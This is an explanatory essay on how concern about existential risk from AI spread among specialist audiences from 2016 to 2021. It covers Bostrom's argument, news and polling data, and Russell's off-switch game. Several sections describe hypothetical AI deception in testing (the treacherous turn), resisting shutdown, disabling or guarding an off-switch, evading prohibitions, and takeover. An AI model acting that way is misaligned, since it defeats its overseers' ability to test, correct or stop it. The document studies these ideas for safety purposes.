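# Concern about existential risk from AI among elite and specialist audiences, 2016–2021

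## What was the concern, and where did it stand at the start of 2016?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. A few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists had discussed it since the 1960s. It reached a mass audience in 2014 and 2015, through a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and warnings from well-known scientists and businessmen. From 2016 to 2021, most public debate about AI was about other worries, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, but authors, donors, research centres and one section of a news site kept discussion of existential risk going. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject back to wide public attention.

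The word "existential" covers more than extinction. For Bostrom (2009), an existential disaster was any event that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive but machines indifferent to them hold power permanently would qualify.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. His 2014 book is about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody had built one, and Bostrom did not claim that anybody was about to. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) and quoted its cautious reading of expert opinion, that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by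 mid-century and might come much sooner or much later. Bostrom's four-step argument is about what would happen afterwards.

The argument begins with the claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal. Bostrom had defended this claim in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and called it the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which can serve one goal as well as another. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the digits of pi, or making paperclips. Bostrom also answered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, he argued, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

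Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish how likely real engineers are to produce a machine with a harmful goal. For that, Bostrom relied on a further point, made rather briefly, that a simple goal is probably easier to build into a machine than the whole range of human values. In the stock example from his colleague Stuart Armstrong, whom Brundage quotes, an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Researchers now call this difficulty alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned.

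Bostrom also argued that most goals, even harmless-sounding ones, give a system reasons to gain resources and resist being switched off. He called this instrumental convergence and credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the idea behind it. A machine built to calculate pi will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if no one programmed it to value survival. It will also calculate more digits if nobody changes its goal, and if it gains intelligence, better technology, and control of more matter and energy. Limiting the goal may not remove these reasons. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action would serve its goal better. Humans could threaten such a machine's goal, and they are also made of material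 it could use.

Bostrom argued that the case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a system with mature technology and no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that faces competitors of similar power or has difficulty obtaining new resources. So the danger depends heavily on whether a single system could get far ahead of everyone else.

That is the matter of the third step, which concerns speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom traced the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom also mentioned that economic growth has jumped before, with the rise of farming and again with industry, and that another jump of similar size would have the world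 economy doubling about every two weeks. He put little weight on this. His main case rests on a ratio, which Brundage summarises:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. While human engineers supply the effort, it changes slowly. Beyond what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear.

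Much of the early criticism was about this step. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, in which case the bottom of the fraction would grow faster than the top. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding strongly affects how fast a technology improves. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so he could not see how one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage, who collected these objections, admired the book but thought it "hardly settles the issue".

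The last step is the escape from human control. A system that pulled far enough ahead of the others could impose its goal on a global scale, whatever that goal was. Bostrom argued that even thorough testing before release might not prevent this, because a weak system with the wrong goal has every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to need to. He called this change of behaviour the treacherous turn. The passage is the best known in the book and also circulates as an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, machines become safer for years as they become smarter, with cars crashing less and military robots killing fewer bystanders. Engineers conclude that smarter machines are safer, so when they see a new, more general AI cooperate in a closed environment, they release it. The treacherous turn need not be planned long in advance.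 A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might be helpful and charming for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better.

If that is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, since a safe system and a patient dangerous one would behave alike. It also means that an ordinary run of good results could not count for much against the argument, which is uncomfortable for a claim about the real world. Bostrom concluded that confinement would not hold. He sorted methods of control into two kinds, set out in the seminar outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*: limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants. He thought limits were unreliable against a system much cleverer than the people controlling it, which left shaping its goals, something nobody knew how to do.

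Each step is uncertain, but Bostrom held that an outcome this bad deserved serious study even at a moderately small probability. Newspaper critics often missed this, as Brundage complained. They pointed to the limits of existing systems, when the claim was that the safety problem might take decades to solve and that work should therefore start early. Brundage also complained that the book suggested little for governments or companies to do. It gave hardly any practical advice on what is now known as AI governance, the study and design of the laws, institutions and norms that steer AI development.

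### The public wave of 2014 and 2015

Prompted by the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, four scientists warned about AI in a May 2014 newspaper article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. They were Hawking, his fellow physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, speculated on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reports both that remark and his appearance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October, which CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes more fully. There he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared building it to "summoning the demon",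 and said he increasingly leaned towards some regulatory oversight. Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates voiced concern the following month, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark led, held a conference in Puerto Rico and released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind and the heads of several large laboratories. Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. He cited the signatures as his reason, noting that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" (announcement reposted in Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The letter was milder than the coverage around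 it. It calls for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Bengio signed it, and published his doubts about an intelligence explosion in the same month. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed it, and in 2016 wrote an article denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that safety research had become respectable among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how many of them accepted Bostrom's argument.

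### Audiences, attention and opinion

The concern reached two audiences. The mass audience, the general public, met the subject through films, headlines and Musk. Elite and specialist audiences, meaning readers of serious non-fiction, large donors, policy staff, academics and AI researchers, met it through the conference, the letter and the grants. By the start of 2016 these smaller audiences already had their own institutions, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000, Bostrom's institute, founded in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Musk's gift was reaching the Oxford and Cambridge centres. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for them, part of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit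 laboratory.

Many of the people involved belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Its early causes included global poverty and animal suffering. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the long-term future as another cause, with AI safety under that heading, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. This choice reflects longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a strong reason to care about existential risks in particular, because extinction would remove every later generation along with the present one. The argument of *Superintelligence* does not depend on longtermism, though, and a reader who cares only about people now alive could accept all four steps and be alarmed.

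Salience, or how readily an issue comes to people's minds unprompted, also differs from opinion, which is what they say when asked about it. A person may never think about AI yet still tell a pollster that it could threaten humanity, so salience can fall sharply while survey answers stay the same. Surveys of researchers add a complication because they usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work as well as people, but the exact wording differs between surveys. News coverage mainly affects salience. It also supplies frames, the angles from which stories present their subject, such as AI as a race or AI as a threat. When Cambridge set up its centre in 2012, some British tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, as Nerlich (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*. This coverage brought the centre some attention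 but told readers little about why anyone was worried.

### Two accounts of the years that followed

There are two accounts of how attention to existential risk from AI changed from 2016 to 2021. In one, interest declined among both specialists and the public once the warnings were no longer news. In the other, the public heard less of the argument, while donors, researchers, policy staff and readers of serious books gave it more time and money than before.

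Both accounts rest on the assumption that mass attention fell. This has to be established first, because media counts and opinion surveys do not all show the same trend. Nerlich, for example, found that English-language news coverage of AI and existential risk increased from around 2017. A count of articles can rise just because newspapers print more about AI in general, so the share of AI coverage that deals with existential risk also matters. If neither the count nor the share fell, both accounts are wrong about the public.

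If mass attention did fall, the specialist record should distinguish a general decline from a shift of attention to specialists. In a general decline, there would be fewer books and papers, smaller grants, and research centres that closed or changed their subject. Growth in all of these during the same years would be evidence against a general decline, but it would not quite prove that attention had moved, because the institutions were expanding in 2015 on money they already had and might have kept expanding regardless of press coverage. Better evidence would be authors, funders or organisations that deliberately turned from the public towards specialists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced such a change in 2013, before the wave of public attention, when it said it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research.

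A handful of donors can pay for books, articles, research posts and policy papers that circulate mostly among the people who wrote them. Output can then grow without a larger audience, so only evidence of readers, staff and citations from outside the original circle could show that the argument had reached new people.

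## Did public attention to AI existential risk fall after 2015?

No one seems to have tracked public attention to existential risk from AI throughout 2016–2021. There are several counts of news articles, some Google search data, one large American opinion survey from 2018, and a series of small surveys that began only after the release of ChatGPT. These sources measure different things, and most miss either the start or the end of the period. Existential risk also competed for attention with worries about AI taking jobs, steering social media, making biased decisions, producing deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) and controlling weapons.

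### How a count can rise while a share falls

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) contains a real example of a topic's article count rising while its share of coverage fell, though the topic was business, not danger. The study used a sample of newspaper articles that mentioned AI, with more articles from years with more coverage. Business was the main topic of 28 of the 67 articles from 2016 (42%) and 43 of the 142 from 2018 (30%).

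- Business articles: 43 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.5 times as many
- All AI articles: 142 ÷ 67 ≈ 2.1 times as many
- Share on business: from 41.8% to 30.3%

A newspaper reader would have come across more business stories about AI in 2018 than in 2016, even though they made up a smaller share of AI coverage. Stories about human extinction could also grow in number while shrinking as a share. The number of stories better indicates how often people encountered the idea, while the share better reflects how prominent it was in what they heard about AI.

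### News coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides a starting point. It covers more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one and mark the hopes and fears in it. One of the fears was loss of control, with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. By the end of the study period, the share of AI articles with this fear was more than three times its level in the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI from 2010 to 2015.

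That increase was from a very small base, and the supposed peak of 2014 and 2015 wasn't high, at least in the *Times*. In thirty years the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, and even this may be too many, since one worker's vote was enough for a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for another concern, military uses, about a fifth were wrong. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Similarly, Garvey and Maskal, cited in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found that most AI news between 1956 and 2018 was positive.

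The clearest sign of a later decline comes from *Contending Frames*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched the news archive LexisNexis for articles from American sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used lists of search terms to look for four frames: AI as a competition, an economic gold rush, the end of work, or a source of "Killer Robots".

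Of the four frames, Killer Robots is the closest to existential risk. An article counted if it mentioned AI along with a term such as "existential risk", "threat to humanity", "autonomous weapons" or "laws of war", or if the word "ban" appeared close to a mention of AI. As a share of AI articles, the frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the Competition frame. In 2020 it was the least common of the four, with 96 occurrences (0.2% of that year's AI articles), compared with 728 for Competition.

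Most terms on the list come from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. Someone can want to ban these weapons without thinking that AI might wipe out humanity, and the argument of *Superintelligence* does not depend on them. Imbrie and colleagues noted that the 2015 peak coincided with a burst of activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They thought a smaller rise in 2017 might be due to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral that year. They interpreted the decline as a sign that early concern about *military* AI had become less salient, at least for the time being. The two subjects overlap, and Elon Musk was the person mentioned most often in Killer Robots articles. But the published totals don't separate articles that contained "existential risk" from those about the laws of war, so the frame is an imperfect proxy for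 attention to existential risk.

The frame's share also depends on the total number of AI articles. The report's percentages imply that about 56,000 of these were from 2020 alone, nearly half of the nine-year total. The Killer Robots frame occurred 480 times over the nine years, including 96 times in 2020, which was double the yearly average of 48 for 2012 to 2019. But its share in 2020 was well below the average for those earlier years, which was a little above 0.5%. The report gives no separate count for 2015, so it is unclear whether the 2020 count exceeded that year's. Some of the growth may also reflect changes in the outlets the archive covered, since Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for them.

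Much of the new material was press releases. Two services that distribute them, PR Newswire and PRWeb, supplied 28% and 10% of the AI articles, compared with 3% from the *New York Times*. But the *Times* had 121 Killer Robots articles, roughly 3% of its AI articles, while PR Newswire had 27, less than 0.1% of its AI articles. An increase in press releases would therefore lower the overall share even if every newspaper kept writing about danger as before. This may have happened, since the shares for competition and the end of work also peaked in 2015, and more press releases would dilute those too. The archive also lacked *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The Verge*, all of which cover technology heavily.

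The search terms probably missed many articles too. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles in which the search had found no frame and judged that six (2.4%) might have contained one. At that rate, the search could have missed about 2,900 of some 122,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only six cases, and it covers all four frames together.

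Chuan and colleagues studied 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Instead of relying on press releases or keyword lists, they had three trained graduate students code each article for its topics, risks and benefits. The percentage of articles that touched on the topic "threat" was highest in 2018, three years after attention had supposedly peaked. The articles were also expressing more worry in general, and the percentage that discussed ethics rose from 8.1% to 26.8% in a single year.

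This result is only weak evidence against a simple decline after 2015. The sample contained only about 24 articles from 2015, so a single article moved that year's figure by four percentage points. "Threat" is also a broader idea than extinction. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it, but coverage of lost jobs, privacy and misuse was fairly specific. A reader in 2018 could easily have got the idea that AI was somehow dangerous without learning any of the argument about goals and control.

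Counts of articles using the phrase also rose. Nerlich searched the Nexis archive on 8 June 2023 for articles that contained "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. She dates the rise from around 2017 in her text, but after 2018 in the caption of her graph. Both dates fall within the period when attention is supposed to have been low. Famous people also kept giving warnings. In July 2017 Musk was quoted in Britain describing AI as "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation", and the following month he and 115 other specialists called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

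Nerlich's figures are raw counts, not shares of total coverage. They also depend on the search phrase, "existential risk", which is a specialists' term. Musk and Hawking worded their 2014 warnings differently, so a search for the phrase will miss some stories from 2014 and 2015 and pick up later ones whose writers had learned the term. Part of the rise may therefore be a change in wording. Even so, that would mean that a term from a small academic field was spreading in the press during the years when the subject had supposedly dropped out of it.

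AI was practically absent through 2015 from a study of newspaper articles that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", so the study shows hardly any peak in 2014 and 2015 from which attention could have fallen. Two scholars, writing for The Conversation, collected every article with either word in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 2023, leaving out those centred on religion and entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Climate change dominated the 2010s, COVID-19 brought a surge of articles about disease, and AI overtook nuclear war for the first time in 2023. The study gives no yearly figures for AI between 2016 and 2021, so it can't show whether coverage rose or fell in those years. It also leaves out articles about AI risk that used neither word, which could include reports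 quoting Musk on summoning the demon.

Existential risk has probably never been a large part of AI news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with danger-related language had increased from 37.7% to 44.8% in more recent coverage. But existential risk appeared in only 6.7% of the North American articles in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), even though that study looked at news about AI's harms.

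### Google searches

Search volume reflects public interest more directly than news counts, which record what editors printed. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) used Google Trends to compare searches for AI with searches for familiar subjects, because Google publishes only relative volumes. For most of the preceding decade, people around the world searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Americans searched for OpenAI less than for Blockbuster Video, a chain of shops that had closed in 2014.

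Stewart did not look up existential risk, and the nearest topic on his list was AI alignment. Searches for it rose over ten years from the level of "digital scent technology" to that of colonising the moon, and roughly quadrupled in the two years before February 2023. Stewart read the trend off a graph and ran no statistical tests. There is no sign of a fall, but alignment was an obscure subject at both ends of the decade. Because it is also a technical term, people frightened by a headline in 2015 are unlikely to have searched for it. The searches are better evidence of growing specialist interest than of what the wider public thought.

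### What Americans said when asked

Zhang and Dafoe conducted the period's main survey in June 2018 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They questioned 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov and weighted the results to represent the population. Both worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the survey came from within the specialist community.

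They asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day, and defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. How good or bad would its effect on humanity be in the long run? 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer whose wording included possible human extinction. Another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, 21% good on balance and 5% extremely good. As the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on this question, reports, 18% said they did not know. (AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016 gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, which is a different kind of number from the percentage of people who pick an answer.)

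About one American in eight chose the worst answer on the list more than two years after the wave of publicity. They may not have thought about it much. Zhang and Dafoe also showed each respondent five problems that AI might cause, chosen at random from 13, and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was to manage. When they combined the two ratings for effects around the world, surveillance, fake and harmful online content, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest. They noted that the media were covering these issues widely at the time.

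The problem closest to a catastrophe was "critical AI systems failure", in which an accident in a military or infrastructure system kills at least 10% of all humans. It ranks last of the 13 problems in the tables from the Center for the Governance of AI. Value alignment, a version of the alignment problem, was fifth for effects around the world, but its description, of machines that might physically harm people while doing their jobs, sounds more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Zhang and Dafoe thought that respondents had rated critical AI systems failure low because it seemed improbable.

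A third set of questions compared AI with other global dangers. Respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance of occurring within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 risks. Natural disasters had 69% and cyberattacks 68%. These percentages are useful only as a ranking, because the survey defined each risk as significantly harming at least a tenth of the world's population, and taken literally the answers would mean expecting about eight such disasters in a decade.

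Zhang and Dafoe suggested two explanations for AI's low position. The average American may not have seen AI as a substantial global risk, or may have been seriously worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. The second explanation fits the 12% better, but it fits less well with the median respondent's estimate of a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2028. People might have expected the machines within ten years and the disaster some time afterwards, or they might not have connected their answers, since few of them had considered the questions before.

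None of this shows a trend. Establishing one would require comparable surveys from 2015 and 2021. Other polls use different questions, and the wording makes a large difference. In a later poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction; an estimated 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Someone could expect advanced AI to turn out extremely badly and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

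### What came to mind unprompted

All these questions mention AI, so they can't measure whether people think of it unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of the subject, has tried to measure this by asking Americans to name the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if their answers include AI, robots or computers, but not if they only mention "technology". The results are in its 2026 post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

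| Survey | Named AI unprompted |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

Each figure comes from a survey of about 300 people on Prolific, a website where members take part in paid studies. The samples were not random, but even if they had been, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points for the first survey and five for the last. The increase from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the increase from 7% to 34% is far too large to be. The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough and admits that some participants do not take the questions seriously. It also has a stake in the result, because it is an advocacy group that wants awareness to grow and believes that this makes regulation more likely.

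The series has no data from 2015 to 2021. Its first survey took place just after ChatGPT came out, when Americans were hearing much more about AI. Awareness at the end of 2021 was therefore probably no higher than 7%, unless it fell during 2022. Most people were probably giving little thought to existential risk from AI at that point. The same may have been true in 2015, when people who read about Musk's demon remark may have soon forgotten it.

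### The sense in which attention fell

The evidence best supports a fall in existential risk's share of AI coverage. Articles in the Killer Robots frame became a smaller part of American AI coverage after 2015, and it is reasonable to suppose that stories about existential risk did too, because other writing about AI was growing so fast. But this inference relies on a proxy made up largely of stories about weapons, in an archive full of press releases, and the hand-coded newspaper sample is evidence against a fall up to 2018.

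There is no good evidence that the number of articles fell. Nerlich's count rose during the period, and the Killer Robots frame was more frequent in 2020 than in an average earlier year. There are no 2015 figures for opinion or unprompted awareness to compare with the later ones.

Both accounts of these years therefore need correcting about the public. Ordinary readers probably came across the idea of existential risk from AI at least as often as in 2015, but among many more stories about other things AI was doing. The coverage of the risk was also thin, usually a quotation from Musk or a vague mention of a threat, so anyone who wanted the reasoning behind it still had to go to a book.

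## How did Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem explain the danger to general readers?

*Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, opens with a story in which a superintelligent machine gradually takes economic and political control of the world almost unnoticed. Barack Obama put the book on his list of favourites for 2018. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, described it as mostly about the ways a superintelligence might be horrible to us. The opening story makes the danger vivid but doesn't explain why a machine would end up working against people. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, mentioned the story as an example of a catastrophe that could arrive quietly, and spent much of the book explaining why a machine would turn out that way.

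### Machines that do what we ask

Stuart Russell came to the subject as an insider. The first edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig in 1995 ended with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, but it reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out the idea on a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery, and the following spring he publicly committed himself to it in a newspaper article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek.

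In Human Compatible, Russell criticised what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective and judge its intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to achieve it. Other fields use the same approach: control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility. A badly chosen objective does little harm while machines are weak, because someone can switch the machine off and try again, but with a very capable machine the same mistake could be irreversible. Russell credited this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made it in 1960 after seeing a program learn to play draughts better than the man who wrote it.

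Russell named the difficulty after King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives tumours to every living human so that it can run millions of trials at once. In another, they ask it to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and the chemical reaction it chooses uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Both systems understand the request and act without malice, but each objective leaves out something people care about, and a powerful optimiser will often push whatever is left out to an extreme.

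Russell also claimed that a mild case had already happened. Social media companies built algorithms to maximise clicks, which an algorithm can do by showing people what they like or by changing what they like. Users with predictable tastes are easier to choose content for, and extreme political views tend to make users more predictable, so, he argued, the algorithms learned to push people towards extremes. The mechanism is plausible, but Russell also blamed it for a resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies, which have many other possible causes. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), sided with Russell about superintelligence but was uneasy about arguments from present-day harms that might not be accurate.

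The rest of the danger comes from the instrumental goals that Bostrom had described. Russell illustrated them with a robot that disables its off-switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." His argument depends less than Bostrom's on an intelligence explosion, which he thought possible but conceded might peter out if improvements in intelligence brought diminishing returns. It requires only that machines more capable than people have the wrong objective, however slowly those machines arrive. Alexander noticed that the index of *Human Compatible* has no entry for "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single agent controlling the whole world.

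### Learning what people want

Russell proposed that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives, and he summed up the alternative in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant these principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for a robot to obey. In slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) had given nearly the same list with "human values" in place of "preferences". In the book, if you could watch two films of lives you might lead, each detailed enough to feel real, your preference is whichever life you would choose. It can cover anything you care about, however far in the future. The machine's goal is to satisfy each person's preferences as far as possible, not to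 find one ideal morality. When people's preferences conflict, Russell's provisional answer was to count everyone equally.

The third principle draws on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell pioneered in 1998, as Dihal notes. A system using it watches behaviour and works out what rewards would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the system receives rewards and works out how to behave. People act differently when they know someone is learning from them, so Russell treated the problem as a game for two players, Harriet the human and Robbie the robot.

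In Russell's example, Harriet values a paperclip at *p* and a staple at $1 − *p*, but Robbie doesn't know *p*. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If he takes two paperclips as a request for 90 more, Harriet gets 92 paperclips, worth 92*p*. If she makes one of each and he adds 50 of each, she gets 51 of each, worth $51 whatever *p* is. She therefore does better making two paperclips when 92*p* is more than $51, so when *p* is above about 55.4 cents. By the same reasoning, she makes two staples if *p* is below about 44.6 cents, and one of each in between.

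On her own, Harriet would make two paperclips whenever *p* was above 50 cents. At 52 cents she makes one of each only because Robbie is watching, so a robot that ignored this would misread her choice. Robbie never learns the exact value of *p*, but he learns enough to act almost exactly as he would if he knew it.

Russell argued against the simpler remedy of forbidding dangerous behaviour, because a clever machine will get round any prohibition that it has a reason to get round. When the logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch, Russell replied that the robot could leave the switch working and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. He compared such rules to tax law, in which legislators have been trying to close loopholes for thousands of years. In his view, the machine needs a reason to leave the switch alone.

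### The off-switch game

Russell and colleagues at Berkeley had tried to supply that reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Two years earlier, Nate Soares and colleagues had looked for a way to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being shut down but otherwise behave as before. The best they managed was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley group wanted one that would prefer to leave the decision to a human.

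In the book's version, Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel. He is unsure how much she would like it for the price. As far as he knows, its net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He has three options:

- Book the hotel at once: the average of −40 and +60 is +10.
- Drop the plan, or "switch himself off": 0.
- Explain the plan and let Harriet decide: 40% × 0 + 60% × 30 = +18.

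Harriet rejects the plan whenever its value to her is below zero, which covers 40% of the range. In the other 60%, the value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Deferring therefore beats booking by 8 points, which is the expected harm that Harriet's veto prevents (a 40% chance of a bad hotel times an average loss of 20).

The result holds for any spread of values. If *U* is the plan's value to Harriet and E means the average over Robbie's uncertainty, then

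E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is what Robbie expects if Harriet blocks every plan that would harm her, and the right side is the best he can expect if he acts alone. Deferring is strictly better whenever he thinks the plan could either help or harm her, even if he is almost sure it will help. The reasoning resembles a theorem proved in 1967 by I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good showed that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse.

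The game depends on demanding assumptions. Robbie must care only about Harriet's preferences, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does. Harriet must know what she wants and answer accordingly. Robbie must understand her answer correctly, and asking her must have no drawbacks.

Russell relaxed some of these assumptions himself. If Harriet's time is valuable, Robbie will ask only when he is unsure enough to make it worthwhile. In the hotel example, he stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 8 points. If Harriet makes mistakes, he is less inclined to defer to her. Russell thought this was right, because a self-driving car shouldn't let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of a motorway.

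But if a machine may overrule a toddler, whether it defers to anyone depends on how it rates that person's judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the decision depend on the machine's confidence in its own judgement and in the human's. People have inconsistent preferences, and in some tasks, such as trading shares within milliseconds, they are too slow to judge. They do, however, know more than the machine about what they want, and in this model that is the main reason to consult them.

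How little error it takes to end deference is clearest in Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The philosopher Sven Neth supposed that the robot was already fairly confident, with the hotel's value anywhere from −10 to +90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 90% × 45 = 40.5, a gain of only half a point. He then added a small chance, ε, that the human's answer is the opposite of what she really wants:

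- Good hotel, correctly approved: 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45
- Bad hotel, wrongly approved: 0.1 × ε × (−5)
- Total value of deferring: 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for Russell's original hotel gives 18 − 26ε, so Robbie would still defer even if nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Deference is therefore fragile when the machine is already confident, as it usually will be after years of learning about its owner. It would also be hard to build a machine that rules out misleading answers. People lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves, and Neth pointed out that a machine unable to consider this possibility would do badly at many tasks that involve people.

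He also questioned whether a machine would always value learning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misled. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines would have to approximate it. Deference is therefore not guaranteed, but these objections don't establish how often it would fail. Neth also noted that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. The game's result is proved for an idealised agent, and how far it applies to any particular AI system is an open question.

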